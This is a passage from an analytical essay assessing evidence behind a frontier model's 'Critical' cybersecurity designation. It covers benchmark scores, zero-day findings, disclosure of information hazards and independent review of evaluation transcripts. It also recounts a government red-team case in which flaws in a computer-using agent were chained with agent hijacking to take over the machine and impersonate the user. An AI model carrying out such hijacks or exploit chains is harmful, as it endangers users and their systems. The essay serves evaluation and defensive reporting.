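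A fall from 100% to 39% would suggest that the original score overstated Astra's ability, though it wouldn't show that memorisation was the reason, because the newer flaws might be harder. Astra's lead over Sol is still large. But all 20 flaws come from one piece of software, so even a perfect score on them would be weak evidence about "many" systems.

During this test, Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attack. This is better evidence for the zero-day condition than any score on known flaws, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has published. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The browser attack started when the browser opened a web page, escaped the sandbox (the barrier that keeps a page away from the rest of the computer), and ran commands on the machine. In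 the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

These are serious attacks, and they match the formal wording far better than ExploitBench does. But the announcement doesn't report how much the experts helped or how many targets Astra tried and failed to exploit, so readers can't tell how close Astra came to "many" systems or to working "without human intervention".

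### Irregular's less sweeping result

Irregular, the company behind CyScenarioBench, also tested Astra for OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for Sol. These challenges use real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and Astra found multiple zero-days while attempting them. Yet Irregular concluded that the capabilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

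| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions are an imperfect guide to how difficult challenges are for models. The zeros on Elite are also hard to interpret without the number of Elite challenges. With one attempt at each, zero successes out of 5 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%, and zero out of 50 with a rate of up to about 7%.

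Irregular's and OpenAI's findings can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Failures elsewhere don't negate one successful attack on a hardened browser, and the two organisations tested different things. Irregular switched off the browser's content sandbox for one of its challenges, and it notes that a real attacker would need a further exploit to escape the sandbox. In OpenAI's assessment, Astra did escape a browser's sandbox. The two teams may also have given the model different budgets, tools or amounts of help, and neither explains exactly what makes a target "hardened" or "fully hardened".

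The two accounts don't conflict about what Astra did, but Irregular's makes a broad reading of the label less plausible. If Astra could routinely defeat many hardened systems by itself, it probably would have beaten at least one fully hardened target in Irregular's tests, but it beat none. The novel-attack condition is easier to meet because it doesn't include the word "many".

AISI's results three months later are mainly relevant to that condition. Anews reports that researchers thought the results supported placing both Astra models at the Critical level. However, the runs on Zero Energy do not qualify as "end-to-end" because of the router fault.

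The label still seems reasonable as a precaution. OpenAI uses it to decide how strongly to guard a model, and waiting until the model indisputably met every part of the definition would mean working with a possibly very dangerous model under weaker protections. Readers should therefore treat "Critical" as OpenAI's decision about protection and use the test results to judge what the model can do. A clearer announcement would name the condition OpenAI believes Astra met and list the evidence for each part of it.

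### Is cyber skill an achievement?

At launch, OpenAI called Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and said in the next sentence that it was the first to reach the Critical level. *Path to Astra* also calls the ExploitBench result a "perfect score". A customer could easily read these phrases as praise for a product, although they partly describe how well Astra can attack computers.

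A good argument for presenting the skill as an achievement is that defenders need it. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used leading models to search a test copy of their own research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real problems. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, two British pilot schemes used such models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems.

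Even writing exploits can help defenders, because a working attack shows which flaws matter. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a CAISI team found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack succeeded about half the time. The attack could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

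The case against praising the skill is that attackers and defenders don't benefit equally. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the exploit works, while a defender has to fix the software, test the fix and get everyone to install it. Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they can also repair them faster. ExploitBench measures none of that repair work, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of whether the model will make anyone safer.

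OpenAI's release plan also weakens the argument from defence, at least for the first weeks. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and expected its safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work. This caution was sensible, but it meant most defenders couldn't yet use the skill OpenAI was advertising.

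A developer who wants credit for helping defenders should publish defensive results, such as how many real flaws the model found, how many of its reports were false alarms, and how many repairs worked. A plain verb is enough for offensive results. If the percentage is included, "Astra wrote working exploits" gives the same information as "Astra achieved a perfect score" and is much less likely to be read as praise.

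### Details that could help an attacker

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. A transcript of a successful attack may contain the exploit, the tools the model built and the approaches it ruled out. Someone who could never have planned the attack might be able to copy it from the transcript. Publishing test questions and solutions can also spoil later evaluations, because future models may learn the answers in training.

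When a test finds a new flaw in real software, the testers usually tell the software's maintainers before telling the public. OpenAI said it was disclosing Astra's two zero-days to the maintainers, and Irregular said it was doing the same with the flaws found in its tests. A report can still describe a flaw in general terms in the meantime. Irregular reported that one flaw affects a widely used open-source database, including the latest version at the time of testing, and that an attacker who can reach the server could run commands on it and read its data. Irregular left out the product's name and the technical details.

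That is enough for a reader to judge how serious the flaw is, but it gives an attacker little help. Irregular also disclosed limits, such as the browser's sandbox being off. Leaving that out would have made the exploit look more powerful than it was, without protecting anyone.

Software flaws usually stop being hazardous once people install the fix, so secrecy about them can have an end date. It shouldn't last indefinitely, because someone else may find the same flaw. Open-weight models lag only months behind the leading ones, so if only Astra can find a flaw in September, a freely available model may be able to find it by the following March, whether or not the maintainers have fixed it.

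If a model explains how to get past a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus, the explanation will be just as useful to a criminal in ten years, because biology has no equivalent of a software update. This is presumably one reason that STREAM, which covers chemical and biological tests, needs a way to handle details that a developer may never be able to publish. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer withhold the hazardous detail, show it to an independent party, and publish that party's statement about the test.

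| Detail | Use to a reader | Use to an attacker | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs, failures and test conditions | High | Low | Publish |
| How an unfixed software flaw works | Moderate | High until people install the fix | Publish after the fix |
| Working exploits and attack tools | Moderate | High | Show to an independent party |
| Hazardous laboratory steps | Moderate | High, perhaps permanently | Show to an independent party |

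### Checking what the public can't see

One objection to withholding details is that it leaves developers' claims unchecked. A company may want its model to look safe enough to release or powerful enough to impress investors, and secrecy can hide exaggeration in either direction. Outsiders cannot confirm from *Path to Astra* alone that the browser attack worked without substantial human help. Reed and colleagues note that some developers already share many evaluation details with government institutes. They argue that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

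Zero Energy supports their argument. The NCSC's experts had helped review the network's design, but the router fault still got through. A small group of reviewers can miss something that a larger group would notice.

However, a full transcript could turn a safety report into a set of instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, and Help Net Security reports that the models' work drew on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. Nobody can read that much text closely enough to be sure of removing every dangerous idea. CAISI's experience with ChatGPT Agent suggests that even experts may not recognise that two apparently harmless flaws form an attack when combined with a third technique.

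Publishing transcripts, exploits and laboratory steps can be dangerous, but that doesn't justify withholding the number of attempts, the amount of human help or the test conditions. A developer can report that experts gave the model three hints without revealing the hints. Much of the missing information about Astra's Critical designation could be published just as safely.

Independent reviewers can check the rest, provided that they choose which transcripts to inspect. If a developer picks the sample, it can leave out the embarrassing runs. With random selection, even a modest sample is informative. If 10% of a large set of transcripts contain a serious problem, such as undisclosed help from a person, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is

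1 − 0.9^n.

This is about 41% for 5 transcripts and 88% for 20. The reviewers would still have to recognise the problem when they saw it, and rarer problems would need a larger sample.

Readers learn almost nothing from the statement "An independent expert reviewed our results." A useful statement should name the reviewers and explain what they saw, how they chose it, whether they reproduced any successes, and whether they agree with the developer's conclusion. It should also disclose who paid them and whether the developer could edit the statement. Irregular's assessment has some of these strengths, because Irregular published it under its own name and reached a less sweeping conclusion than OpenAI did. Irregular also uses the assessment to thank OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security. This is a reminder that evaluators often depend on the goodwill of the companies they evaluate,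 though it is not evidence of bias.

Government institutes can face the same problem. ITPro reports that AISI "has once again been given access" to major American models before their release, which suggests the access had lapsed. An institute that relies on voluntary access may hesitate to publish a damaging statement because the company could shut it out of the next test. Attestation would be more convincing if reviewers had a guaranteed right to see the evidence and publish their disagreement, with only hazardous details removed.
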